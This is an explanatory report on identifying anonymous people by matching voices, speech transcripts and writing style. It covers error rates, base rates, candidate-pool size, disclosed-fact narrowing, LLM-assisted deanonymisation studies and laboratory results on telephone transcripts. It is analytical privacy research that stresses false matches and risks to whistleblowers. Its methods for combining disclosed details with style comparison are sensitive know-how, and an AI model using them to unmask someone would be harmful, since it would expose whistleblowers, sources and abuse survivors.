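# Identifying anonymous people by matching speech transcripts, voices and online writing: risks, safeguards and legal limits

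## What speaker and author matching is, and who relies on anonymity

Speaker matching and author matching estimate whether two samples of speech or writing come from the same person. Forensic linguists use them to analyze ransom calls and threatening notes, banks use them to check callers who claim to own an account, and literary scholars use them to study books published without an author's name. The same techniques can expose people who meant to stay anonymous.

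An engineer who leaves a company might post an unsigned review of it on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. The company still has three years of her emails, and recordings of meetings in which she spoke. It can compare the review with the emails to judge whether the same person wrote both. The journalist Kelsey Piper raised a similar case in April 2026, after an AI model had recognised her unpublished drafts as hers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported her warning that employers will soon find out who wrote such a review by giving the text to a chatbot.

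The company's task depends on whether it already has a suspect. If it suspects this engineer, it has to decide whether the same person wrote the review and the engineer's known writing, which researchers call verification. If it suspects nobody in particular and has 200 former employees on file, it has to find which of them, if any, wrote the review, which is called identification or attribution. The 200 people are the candidate pool, and their old emails are the known samples.

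Anyone who can do verification can do identification by repeating it. Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues (2023) point out that any attribution case can be split into verification cases, one for each candidate, in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023*, a report on a recurring competition in text forensics. So the company compares the review with the emails of each of its 200 former employees and looks at who scores highest.

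The highest-scoring candidate may still be the wrong person, because software that has to choose from the list will always choose somebody, even if the real author was a contractor whose emails the company never kept. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of the field, defines attribution as this kind of closed search, in which the author comes from a fixed set of candidates. An open search also allows the answer "none of these". One way to reach that answer is the impostors method, which checks whether the review resembles the engineer's emails more than it resembles texts by unrelated people.

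Someone can establish that two Reddit accounts belong to one person without knowing who that person is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this linking of accounts from attaching a real identity to an account, and from the reverse search, in which someone who knows a person's identity, such as a stalker, looks for the account that person writes under. Deanonymisation covers all three. Linking tends to lead to naming, because once two accounts are joined, a workplace mentioned on one applies to the other as well.

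### Voice, style and disclosed facts

Three things can connect an anonymous sample to a person: the sound of the voice, the manner of expression, and the facts the person discloses. Suppose a researcher interviews a nurse about hospital closures, promises anonymity, and publishes this (invented) extract from the transcript:

> Yeah, no, so, um, I did nights on the dialysis ward for, what, six years? And like I say, the ro- the rota was a joke [laughs]. Then they shut us the week before Easter, and I went back to teaching cello, which, you know, is what I actually trained for.

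Acoustic matching compares properties of the sound, such as pitch and speed of articulation, so it requires a recording. Anyone who got hold of the audio file could compare it with, for instance, a video of the same woman introducing her pupils at a concert. A transcript removes that possibility. Software that disguises the voice also does so to some degree, but Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023) observe in *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* that such tools change the sound and not the words.

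Much of a speaker's style survives transcription. The nurse opens with "Yeah, no, so", asks herself a question in mid-sentence, says "like I say" and restarts a word. Aggazzotti and colleagues list habits that may distinguish a speaker: fillers such as "um", discourse markers such as "well" and "I mean", and backchannels, the "uh-huh" with which a listener keeps a conversation going. Recognising someone from these habits is called speaker attribution from transcripts. It is the spoken counterpart of stylometry, the measurement of writing habits.

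However, some of what looks like a speaker's style in a transcript comes from the transcriber. The telephone calls that Aggazzotti and colleagues studied have two transcripts, one with capitals and punctuation and one with almost none. People also write differently from how they speak. Stamatatos and colleagues print an interview and some emails by the same young person. The interview is full of "erm" and "like", while the emails open with "Hi" and close with "Many thanks". Little on the surface suggests that they came from the same person.

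The facts a speaker mentions can also identify her. The nurse gives no name, hospital or town, but she says that she worked nights in dialysis for six years, that the unit closed the week before Easter, and that she teaches the cello. Thousands of people fit each of these details, but very possibly only one fits all three. Lermen and colleagues recall the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's demonstration that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Their own work applies the same logic to ordinary prose. In a summary that the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, they say that a large language model (LLM, a system trained on vast amounts of text that can read, compare and write text) can infer a person's home, work and interests from a handful of comments, and then search the web for a match.

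A precaution against one of these signals may do nothing about the others. Distorting the nurse's voice does not remove the detail about the cello, and tidying her sentences into standard prose removes "like I say" but not the dialysis ward. Studies of matching also differ in which signal they measure. Researchers who want to measure style try to keep subject matter out of the test, which is known as topic control, because two texts can look alike merely by being about the same thing. Aggazzotti and colleagues even deleted the first five utterances of every transcript, because callers' introductions, which included their names, were helping the software. Lermen and colleagues instead use what people say as their main signal. A good result in one kind of study is therefore weak evidence about the other kind of matching.

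### How a matcher works

Matching software needs enough speech or text to compare. In its 2024 speaker evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied one or three segments from a known speaker, each roughly 10, 30 or 60 seconds long, and segments from an unknown speaker lasting 5 to 60 seconds (NIST, 2024). For text, Stamatatos and colleagues joined short emails until each sample reached at least 2,000 characters. Short utterances often give unreliable results, according to the review *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026).

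The software next turns each sample into a list of numbers. In stylometry, these can be plain counts. Suppose the nurse says "um" 12 times per thousand words, "you know" 8 times and "basically" once, which gives the list (12, 8, 1). The list for the woman in the concert video is (10, 9, 2), and the list for a former colleague is (2, 1, 14). Real systems count far more than three things. In *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) combine features of characters, words, sentences and style. One simple method that performs well counts every run of four characters.

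The alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sample of speech or writing. The network is trained on many speakers or authors so that samples from the same person get similar numbers. A stored voice embedding is one form of voiceprint. Embeddings can be powerful, but it is hard to say what any single number in them means. Aggazzotti and Smith report that judges, attorneys and forensic scientists prefer methods whose workings they can inspect.

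Two lists then yield one similarity score. A common choice is cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists point in the same direction, whatever their size:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score for the nurse and the woman in the video is 194 / (14.5 × 13.6), or about 0.99. For the nurse and the colleague it is about 0.22. The voice system in *ReDimNet2+* (2026) computes the same kind of score from embeddings of four-second windows of audio. NIST asks for a log-likelihood ratio instead. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the target person is speaking than if someone else is. A score of zero means the recording is equally probable either way, and a score of 2.3 means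 it is ten times as probable if the target is speaking.

Finally, a person has to choose a threshold, and the software reports a match only for scores above it. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether 0.99 is high enough. If most people in the region say "um" and "you know" about as often as the nurse does, many strangers will score 0.99 too.

Some newer methods combine these steps. Anyone can paste a text into an LLM and ask who wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, giving the models no candidate list, web access or writing samples. The known samples in this case are whatever the person had published that ended up in the model's training data.

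### Measuring the errors

A matcher can wrongly attribute samples from two different people to one person, or fail to match two samples from the same person. Raising the score required for a match tends to reduce the first error and increase the second. In a hypothetical test of eight pairs of samples, the four same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.55, and the four different-person pairs score 0.78, 0.60, 0.41 and 0.30.

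| Threshold | Same-person pairs missed | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

At a threshold of 0.65, both kinds of error occur at a rate of 25%, and this shared rate is called the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, and guessing gives 50%. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) describes how engineers find the EER by sweeping the threshold across the whole range of scores. Aggazzotti and Smith put the EER of the best voice systems at around 1% under favourable conditions.

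The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair. The eight pairs allow sixteen such comparisons, and the same-person pair scores higher in thirteen of them. The AUC is therefore 13/16, or 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

EER and AUC measure verification performance. Searches need precision and recall, because a search can also end without an answer. Suppose someone tries to unmask 100 anonymous posters, 80 of whom are in the candidate pool. The software names 50 posters and abstains on the rest, and 45 of the names are right. Precision is the share of names that are right, 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of posters in the pool whom the software named correctly, 45 out of 80, or 56%. The other five names belong to people who may be blamed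 for posts they did not write.

Someone who wants only a few sure matches to act on can raise the threshold and accept low recall. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall at 90% or 99% precision. Even 5% recall across 100,000 accounts would identify 5,000 people.

### Who relies on anonymity

Whistleblowers and journalists' sources are obvious examples of people who rely on anonymity. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) adds journalists themselves and researchers in sensitive areas, who may hide their authorship for safety or to stay impartial. The organisation with the strongest motive to identify a whistleblower usually holds years of that person's emails. Political dissidents have a similar problem where the state can obtain their calls and messages. Survivors of abuse may be in danger from a former partner, who can recognise a turn of phrase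 or a story about a particular holiday without a database.

Research interviewees, peer reviewers and ordinary internet users also rely on anonymity. Interviewees speak on the understanding that nobody will trace the transcript to them. The AI company Anthropic, for example, released partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists, some of whom talked about projects they had also described in papers under their own names. Academic peer reviewers criticise colleagues who may later judge their work, and they too have usually published a good deal under their own names. Millions of people post about their health, debts, marriages or employers under made-up usernames. Most of them have never had a serious enemy and have taken few precautions.

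That last group may have the most to lose from automation. Lermen and colleagues argue that LLMs mostly pick up clues a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but at a lower cost. Pseudonymous posters were safe largely because nobody would pay an investigator to spend hours on them. Governments could now link accounts to names in order to watch dissidents and journalists, companies could tie forum posts to customer records for advertising, and criminals could gather personal details for more convincing scams. Lermen and colleagues also mention groups that want to find an organisation's key employees and win their trust online. Employers could also try to identify the author of a bad review.

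Many uses of matching are legitimate, and some protect people who rely on anonymity, for example by helping to find whoever sent them anonymous threats. Aggazzotti and Smith mention ransom calls, covert recordings, alleged suicide notes and the "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a grandchild who urgently needs money. Stamatatos and colleagues add threats on social media, phishing emails, plagiarism and literary works of disputed authorship.

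In cases like these the investigator often already has a suspect. Aggazzotti and Smith imagine a homeowner who gets an unsigned, threatening note about the state of the yard and suspects the neighbour. The homeowner needs only one comparison, or a handful if the whole street is under suspicion, and other evidence can confirm or rule out the result. Someone searching a forum for the author of one post may run a hundred thousand comparisons, each of which could produce a false match.

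## How error rates and the number of candidates decide whether someone is identified

Suppose a matching program accepts 90% of pairs of samples from the same person (its hit rate) and 1% of pairs from two different people (its false-match rate). A recruitment agency uses it to find out who wrote the engineer's Glassdoor review, comparing the review with writing samples from 10,000 people in her industry, including her. The program has a 90% chance of accepting the engineer, but it will also accept about 1% of the other 9,999 people, which is roughly 100 wrong names.

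Her former employer has an easier task because it knows that only five engineers left in the months before the review appeared. Running the same program on those five produces 0.04 false matches on average.

The agency can fix its search by raising the threshold. At a stricter setting, the program might accept only 30% of same-person pairs but just one in a million different-person pairs. It would then miss the engineer seven times out of ten, but the agency could trust the names it did get.

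| Hit rate | False-match rate | Candidates | Right names expected | Wrong names expected | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 30% | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 97% |

Even the strict setting would produce 10 wrong names for every 3 right ones among a million candidates. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015) gives a general upper limit on precision of recall / (recall + n × f), where n is the number of candidate profiles and f is the chance that any one of them is a false match.

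Engineers who build voice watchlists call this the false-alarm problem. *VoxWatch* (Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero, 2023) measured it by comparing five-second clips from celebrity interviews with a list of known speakers. The threshold was set so that the program missed 5% of the people on the list. With 50 people on the list, 2.4% of clips from strangers set off a false alarm. With 500, 16.1% did. In ordinary one-to-one tests, the same program had an equal error rate of about 1%. If errors in each comparison were independent, the false-alarm rate with 500 people would have been about 22%, so assuming independence slightly overstates the problem.

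How fast accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows depends on the technique. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted one formula to 476 curves of accuracy against pool size. In one of their illustrations, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. They forecast that a face-recognition system could pick the right person from one photograph 62% of the time among everyone on Earth. For authorship attribution, they used results from a neural network tested on 500 authors and forecast that accuracy would fall steeply once the pool exceeds 100 to 1,000 people. They conclude that recognising a commenter among the known members of a small forum is a real risk, while searching a whole country might work only for a few people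 with unusual styles or topics. The newer LLM-based search by Lermen and colleagues, which relies on the facts people disclose, loses accuracy much more slowly.

### Likelihood ratios and odds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if both samples come from the same person, divided by its probability if they come from different people. NIST asks voice systems to report the logarithm of this ratio. For a program that only accepts or rejects, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the hit rate divided by the false-match rate. That is 90 for the agency's program at its first setting and 300,000 at the strict one.

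Bayes' rule then says what to believe after the comparison:

odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 50, the author is certainly in the pool, and every candidate was equally likely at the start. On a shortlist of five, the odds on any one person start at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 50 gives 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. In a pool of 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same evidence raises them to about 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%.

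*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes the verbal scale that European forensic institutes use for these ratios. A ratio of 50 is "moderate" support, 500 is "moderately strong" and 5,000 is "strong". Yet in a pool of 10,000 people, even a ratio of 5,000 leaves only a one-in-three probability that the matched person is the right one.

Treating the likelihood ratio as the final odds is the prosecutor's fallacy. Cuellar's example is a purse thief with red hair and brown eyes in a city of two million, where 200 people fit that description. The thief is 10,000 times as likely to fit it as a random resident, but with no other evidence, a suspect who fits it is still just one of 200. Forensic practice guards against this mistake by dividing the work. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), an analyst of writing should report only the ratio and leave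 the prior odds to the court. An employer or an amateur detective has to supply both numbers, and may well forget the prior odds.

DNA evidence can remain reliable in a large search because chance matches are very rare. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, puts the probability that two strangers' standard DNA profiles match at around one in a trillion or less, so a search of a million profiles should produce almost no false matches. Chance matches in writing style can't be assumed to be this rare.

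### When the author may not be in the pool

The agency's calculation assumed that the author was among its 10,000 people. If she isn't, every name it gets is wrong. Lermen and colleagues allow for this with a formula:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1−π)·FPIR)

- π (pi) is the base rate, the share of searches in which the person sought is in the pool at all.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall.
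- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of searches with the person in the pool that return a wrong name.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches without the person in the pool that return any name.

These rates describe whole searches, so they already include the effect of pool size. FMR here is not the 1% chance of a false match in a single comparison. The agency's program at its first setting would have an FPIR of practically 100%, because it would almost always accept somebody among 10,000 strangers.

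Suppose a better system has a TPR of 60%, an FMR of 5% and an FPIR of 5%. Its precision depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of searches with the person in the pool | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

The remedy is to abstain more often, which lowers both FMR and FPIR but also reduces recall somewhat. Much of the difficulty is knowing when to abstain. Peri and colleagues found that once a program has correctly determined that a clip belongs to someone on the watchlist, it picks the right person more than 99% of the time.

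It takes a lot of data to show that a system abstains well enough when there is no match. Lermen and colleagues report 9% recall at 90% precision even when only one search in 10,000 has a match to find. That requires an FPIR of about one in a million, but they measured it on only 5,000 unmatched profiles. A single error among those would have put precision below 5%, so the result depends on there having been none. But a system with a true FPIR of 0.06% could also make no errors in 5,000 searches, and its precision would be under 2%. The result is encouraging for a searcher, but it doesn't establish how precise the system is when matches are that rare.

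A searcher needs calibrated confidence to judge when to abstain: about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Raw similarity scores can be a poor measure of confidence. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the best candidate's score hardly distinguished people who had a match in the pool from people who didn't. Language models can state their own confidence, but not always reliably. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which tested models on 822 anonymised interviews, found that keeping only the answers labelled "High" or "Very High" improved precision with little downside, although one model's "High" label was useless. DeepSeek had the highest average confidence and the lowest accuracy of the models Desai and colleagues tested.

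A model that is well calibrated on a test may be overconfident on its next task. If every author in the test was in the candidate pool, but most authors in the next task are missing from it, matches labelled 90% confident will be correct less than 90% of the time.

### Shrinking the pool with disclosed facts

A searcher who can't improve the matcher can often narrow the list of candidates before comparing styles, using facts such as the nurse's dialysis ward, the ward's closure before Easter and her cello teaching.

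Information theory uses bits to measure how much a fact narrows the pool of candidates. One bit halves the number of possible people, and a fact that is true of a fraction p of the population supplies −log₂(p) bits. Singling out one person among eight billion takes just under 33 bits, because 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calculates that a birthday without the year is worth 8.5 bits and that living in one Louisville postal district, which had 452 residents in 2007, is worth 23.8 bits. Together they supply 32.3 bits, which leaves perhaps a couple of people, and adding gender would probably identify the person.

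Combining disclosed facts with a comparison of style can identify someone when neither would be enough alone. Suppose the nurse is one of 10,000 people who might have given the interview, and her three details are true of one in 10, one in 10 and one in 20 of them. If the details are independent, together they fit one person in 2,000, which is about 11 bits of information. That leaves the nurse and about five others. A style comparison with a likelihood ratio of 50 then raises the probability that she is the speaker to about 91%, compared with about 0.5% if the same comparison were applied to all 10,000 without the details.

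The 33-bit rule is a rough guide because it assumes people are spread evenly over the possible answers. Rocher and colleagues calculate that data with an average of 40 bits could correctly identify from 45% to 99% of the world's population, depending on how unevenly people are distributed. Someone with a common job in a large city is harder to single out than the average suggests, while a dialysis nurse who plays the cello is easier.

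The multiplication also fails when the clues are not independent. EFF notes that a star sign adds no information once the birthday is known. If we know only that the birthday is in December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.6 bits instead of 3.6. The same mistake had serious consequences in the British case of Sally Clark, whose two babies died suddenly. Cuellar recounts how an expert witness squared the chance of one such death, about one in 8,500, to get one in 73 million for two, wrongly treating deaths in the same family as independent.

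Candidates' style and content can overlap in the same way. Medical vocabulary doesn't help tell candidates apart if the searcher has already narrowed the pool to dialysis nurses, and local phrases don't help if all the candidates come from one town. The false-match rate on a shortlist like this may therefore be well above the 1% measured on random strangers. The employer's five engineers might also resemble one another, because they spent years writing the same kinds of reports.

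Searchers can also fool themselves by counting coincidences. Pollanen considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about one in 10³⁵. But if any 15 of the 1,000 count as a match, the system will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. Someone who reports that two accounts share 15 habits should therefore also say how many habits they compared. Pollanen adds that correlated attributes make false alerts even more common.

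### When an identification is plausible

A searcher needs known samples to match style or voice, and will have no writing samples from a person who has never published anything or sent the searcher a message. Facts can sometimes be used instead, since a staff list or a concert programme can point to the nurse without containing anything she wrote.

The anonymous material also has to be long enough. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* cites a study of novels in English and several other languages in which reliable attribution took about 5,000 words, and more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. Verification can work with much less text. In a German benchmark, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. For voices, Peri and colleagues found that longer clips helped up to about 30 seconds and only marginally after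 that. When someone discloses personal facts, a single sentence about dialysis and cello lessons may be enough.

To identify an author, a searcher needs a small pool of candidates or a way to shrink a large one without losing the author. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, an AI agent narrowed the pool poorly when it used web search and its own knowledge. With a prepared database of authors, its list of 20 candidates included the true author 78.1% of the time, and its list of 100 did so 93.1% of the time. The shorter list makes the final comparison easier, but it left out the author more than a fifth of the time, and the searcher won't know when that has happened.

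Finally, a wrong match has to do the searcher little harm. A newspaper that names the wrong whistleblower may face a lawsuit, so it needs strong evidence. A scammer who sends personalised messages to 100 people loses almost nothing if 99 of them are the wrong target. The recruitment agency could stop recommending anyone on its list of 101 people. It would then have a 90% chance of punishing the engineer, even though 99% of the program's matches are wrong, and 100 other people would stop getting job offers through the agency without learning why.

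### The harm of wrong and right matches

Some people are more exposed to false matches than others. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, point out that just being listed as a possible author can bring scrutiny in a forensic investigation. They counted how often five systems ranked each author in the top 10 for texts by somebody else. In a set of 111,396 Reddit users, one system did this to one author 39 times as often as chance would predict. Even the most accurate system did so almost 10 times as often for one author. The authors most at risk were those closest to the average of all the embeddings, the numerical representations the systems use to compare writing. A system with an overall false-match rate of 1% can therefore have a much higher rate for people whose writing is close to that average.

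A correct match usually causes the harm the anonymous person feared, and their anonymity cannot be restored. More accurate matching wrongly identifies fewer bystanders but exposes more of the people who had reason to hide.

A person who is wrongly matched had no reason to take precautions and may not know what the accusation is based on. They can deny having written the review, but the real author would deny it too. Only the real author could clear the accused for certain, and coming forward would mean giving up their own anonymity.

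## Laboratory tests on recordings and speech transcripts

The recruitment agency's program accepted 1% of strangers, which is ordinary for software that compares clean voice recordings. Software that compares only the words in transcripts does much worse. In laboratory tests, off-the-shelf versions mostly have equal error rates between 25% and 50%, and the rates are towards the upper end when researchers prevent the software from using the topic of conversation as a clue.

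### Matching voices

A modern voice matcher is a neural network trained on recordings of thousands of people to identify who is speaking. The network processes slices of sound a few hundredths of a second long and pools the results over the whole recording, so a five-second clip and a five-minute one both yield an embedding (a list of numbers) of the same length. After training, engineers discard the part that named the training speakers and keep the part that computes embeddings, which also works for people who weren't in the training recordings.

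*The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites systems published between 2019 and 2021 that had equal error rates of 1% or less in good conditions. Besides the voice itself, the embeddings are also affected by accent, emotion and even some of the words spoken.

Conditions outside the laboratory are usually worse. Background noise and a change of channel (the microphone or telephone line) have made voice matching harder for decades. Aggazzotti and Smith note that error rates can stay fairly low in forensic work if, among other things, there are at least a few seconds of audio and the system is trained partly on data from the case. People's voices also change over the course of a day. The nurse's interview and the video of her pupils' concert were recorded with different microphones in different rooms, and in the video she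 is addressing an audience, so someone comparing the two should expect an error rate above 1%.

Disguise is a bigger problem for the searcher, because most smartphones can now read typed text aloud in a synthetic voice. Cloning software can imitate a particular person's voice, so a strong acoustic match may point to somebody who never said the words.

Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, tested how well disguising a speaker's voice protects their identity in a long conversation. They transcribed telephone calls by machine, then had the transcripts read aloud by a synthetic voice blended from those of five or six other people. A voice matcher could no longer link the result to the original speaker, but a program that used only the words still could, and it improved as it received more utterances. Rewriting the words as well made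 that program less effective.

Their voice matcher had no access to disguised samples, so the test probably overstates how well the disguise works. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), the report of a competition in disguising voices, assumes a better-equipped attacker who has several recordings of each speaker and the same disguising software. Even in this competition's data, the words contain clues to who is speaking. In *You Are What You Say* (2025), Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues adapted the language model BERT to match speakers by their words alone. On data from a related contest, its mean equal error rate was 35%.

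### Telephone calls between strangers

Much of what researchers know about matching transcripts comes from the Fisher corpus, a collection of 11,699 telephone calls published in 2004. The organisers paired people who mostly didn't know each other, gave each pair a random topic, such as whether they preferred eating at home or in restaurants, and let them talk for up to ten minutes. Many people took part in several calls, so the corpus includes the same people talking about different topics.

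Aggazzotti and colleagues built pairs of transcripts from these calls. Each transcript holds one person's side of one call, without the introductions, and runs to about 1,400 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in roughly 100 utterances. The researchers made three versions of this verification test:

- **No topic control.** Same-person pairs come from two calls by one speaker, and different-person pairs come from two speakers on two calls, whatever the topics.
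- **Same topic.** Different-person pairs come from two calls with the same assigned topic, while same-person pairs come from calls with different topics.
- **Same call.** Different-person pairs are the two sides of a single conversation. The same-person pairs stay as they were.

The controls make transcripts from different people more similar in subject matter. Without any control, they share 8.9% of their nouns on average. That rises to 12.0% when the transcripts are on the same topic and 20.3% when they come from the same call. Transcripts from the same person share about 11% with or without the controls.

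The researchers then ran programs built for written text, without any training on speech. This table gives their AUC on transcripts with almost no punctuation or capitals:

| Program | What it mainly compares | No topic control | Same topic | Same call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character four-grams | Runs of four characters | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| LUAR | Habits learned from a million Reddit authors | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
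| Weighted word counts | Shared words | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| CISR | Style, with topic held constant in training | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SBERT | Meaning | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

In the same-call test, three of the five programs perform close to chance. CISR's score drops least because its developers trained it to ignore subject matter, but its score was lower to begin with.

SBERT's 0.28 is far worse than guessing because the model scores texts by similarity of meaning. It usually gives two strangers discussing the same film a higher score than one woman discussing a film one day and her holidays another.

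The same-call test may be so hard partly because people tend to adapt their speech to whoever they are talking to, so two strangers may sound more alike by the end of a call. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of shared subject matter.

An employer trying to identify the speaker in an anonymous recording of a meeting would face a task similar to the two harder tests, because colleagues talk about the same projects. A test that doesn't control for topic is closer to telling an engineer apart from members of the public, which is easier and less useful.

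LUAR also did worse on transcripts typed with ordinary punctuation and capitals. Without topic control, its AUC was 0.71 on these, 0.80 on the plainer ones, and 0.84 once the researchers had also removed brackets around laughter and unclear words. The formatting hardly affected other programs.

Scores rose as transcripts lengthened from 25 to 75 utterances per speaker, then mostly levelled off, with small gains by 135. A whole interview therefore provides roughly as much text as this kind of software can use. A three-sentence newspaper quotation is far shorter than the shortest sample in the test.

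### Why training raised the scores so much

Aggazzotti and colleagues next fitted a small classifier on top of each program, using about 3,300 pairs from people who did not appear in the test. SBERT's AUC in the same-call test rose from 0.28 to 0.94, and LUAR's from 0.55 to 0.89. A version of LUAR that they trained on Fisher transcripts from the start reached 0.95, the highest score in the study.

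These programs now did better on the test designed to be hardest than on the one with no topic control. The researchers suspect that SBERT had learned to treat shared nouns as a sign of two different speakers. A classifier can do well that way in the same-call test, because different people share 20.3% of their nouns and one person's two calls share 11.2%.

That rule works only because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Anyone who applied it to the nurse would count her mentioning dialysis in two recordings as evidence that the speakers were two different women. The results support the suspicion. After training on same-call pairs, SBERT scored only 0.53 on pairs without topic control, barely better than chance.

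The same doubt applies to the 0.95. The test with no topic control is a safer guide to what training can achieve. In that test, as often in life, shared nouns are weak evidence that two transcripts come from the same speaker. The version of LUAR trained on Fisher transcripts reached 0.91 there, with an equal error rate of about 17%. To match that result, a searcher needs a large collection of transcripts of the same kind of conversation, with the speakers labelled. A company that records and transcribes all its meetings has such a collection, but a stranger trying to identify the nurse probably doesn't.

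### Transcripts with machine errors

Human typists produced the Fisher transcripts, but software now produces most transcripts. Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues ran the same calls through five automatic transcription systems, whose word error rates ranged from 14% to 32%. The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

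One might expect a transcript with every third word wrong to be useless for recognising anybody. In the same-topic test, LUAR's AUC hardly moved:

| Transcript | Word error rate | LUAR's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Human typists | taken as 0% | 0.71 |
| Gigaspeech | 14% | 0.73 |
| AssemblyAI | 19% | 0.73 |
| Switchboard | 21% | 0.74 |
| Whisper | 26% | 0.67 |
| TED-LIUM | 32% | 0.72 |

One explanation is that many transcription errors don't make speakers harder to tell apart. A system that writes "um" where the typist wrote "umm", or "because" for "cause", has a higher error rate, but it makes the same change for every speaker. The researchers checked this by hiding different kinds of words and found that a large share of the errors were in fillers, contractions and other small words.

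Transcription errors may also carry information about the speaker. One caller pronounced "operas" unusually, roughly as "AH-puh-ruhz". The human typist wrote "operas", which hid the unusual pronunciation, but one system transcribed "soap operas" as "soap all barage". If software mishears the same person in the same way on every call, its errors leave a faint trace of that person's accent in the text.

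To test how poor a transcript can be before matching fails, the researchers ran the English calls through a speech recognition system built for German. Its word error rate was 90%, and it produced strings like "extremie" and "agrie" for "extremely" and "agree". The matchers still worked about as well on average. The researchers then replaced every word in every transcript with one obscure word, "lucubratory", and scores stayed above chance because people differ in how long they talk at a stretch. Scores fell to chance only when the researchers cut every utterance to ten words.

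That last clue may depend heavily on this corpus. In a second version of the Fisher transcripts, which starts a new utterance whenever the other person interjects, the single-word test gave an AUC of about 0.57 instead of 0.67. Four of the five automatic systems also received the human typists' markings of when each person spoke. Software that had to detect the turns itself might capture this information less accurately.

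A searcher who trains a matcher also has to use the same kind of transcript for training as for matching. When the researchers trained on human transcripts and tested on automatic ones, LUAR's AUC was 0.10 lower than when they used automatic transcripts for both, and the four-gram program's was 0.35 lower. They warn against using any of these methods in forensic cases, and think the untrained programs' AUC of around 0.70 may be a better indication of real performance than the 0.90 reached with training.

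### StyloSpeaker, an explainable matcher

Aggazzotti and Smith built StyloSpeaker, a program that uses features a person can see in the text. It counts 390 function words ("the", "in"), 69 function phrases and 18 punctuation marks, and compares contractions with their full forms. It measures word and sentence length, vocabulary richness and readability. It also counts the most common short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech, up to 2,000 of each kind.

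For each pair of transcripts, StyloSpeaker takes the difference between the two values of every feature, ignoring which is larger. A logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, then estimates whether one person is speaking. The AUCs were:

| Transcript style | No topic control | Same topic | Same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and capitals | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.893 |
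| Almost none | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.862 |

On the punctuated transcripts, StyloSpeaker beat every trained neural program except in the same-call test, where SBERT scored 0.94 and LUAR 0.91. Aggazzotti and Smith report the same ranking on the plainer transcripts, but StyloSpeaker's lead is less certain. In the original Fisher study, a trained LUAR scored 0.87 on the same-topic pairs, above StyloSpeaker's 0.83.

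The paper's appendix lists an equal error rate of 47% for the same version of StyloSpeaker without topic control. That figure and the AUC of 0.86 cannot both come from the same scores, because with an equal error rate of e the AUC can be at most 1 − e², or 0.78 here. The 47% may have been calculated from the classifier's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. A variant that uses products of the features as well as differences has consistent figures, with an AUC of 0.82 and an equal error rate of 30%, so it is a better guide to how often the method errs.

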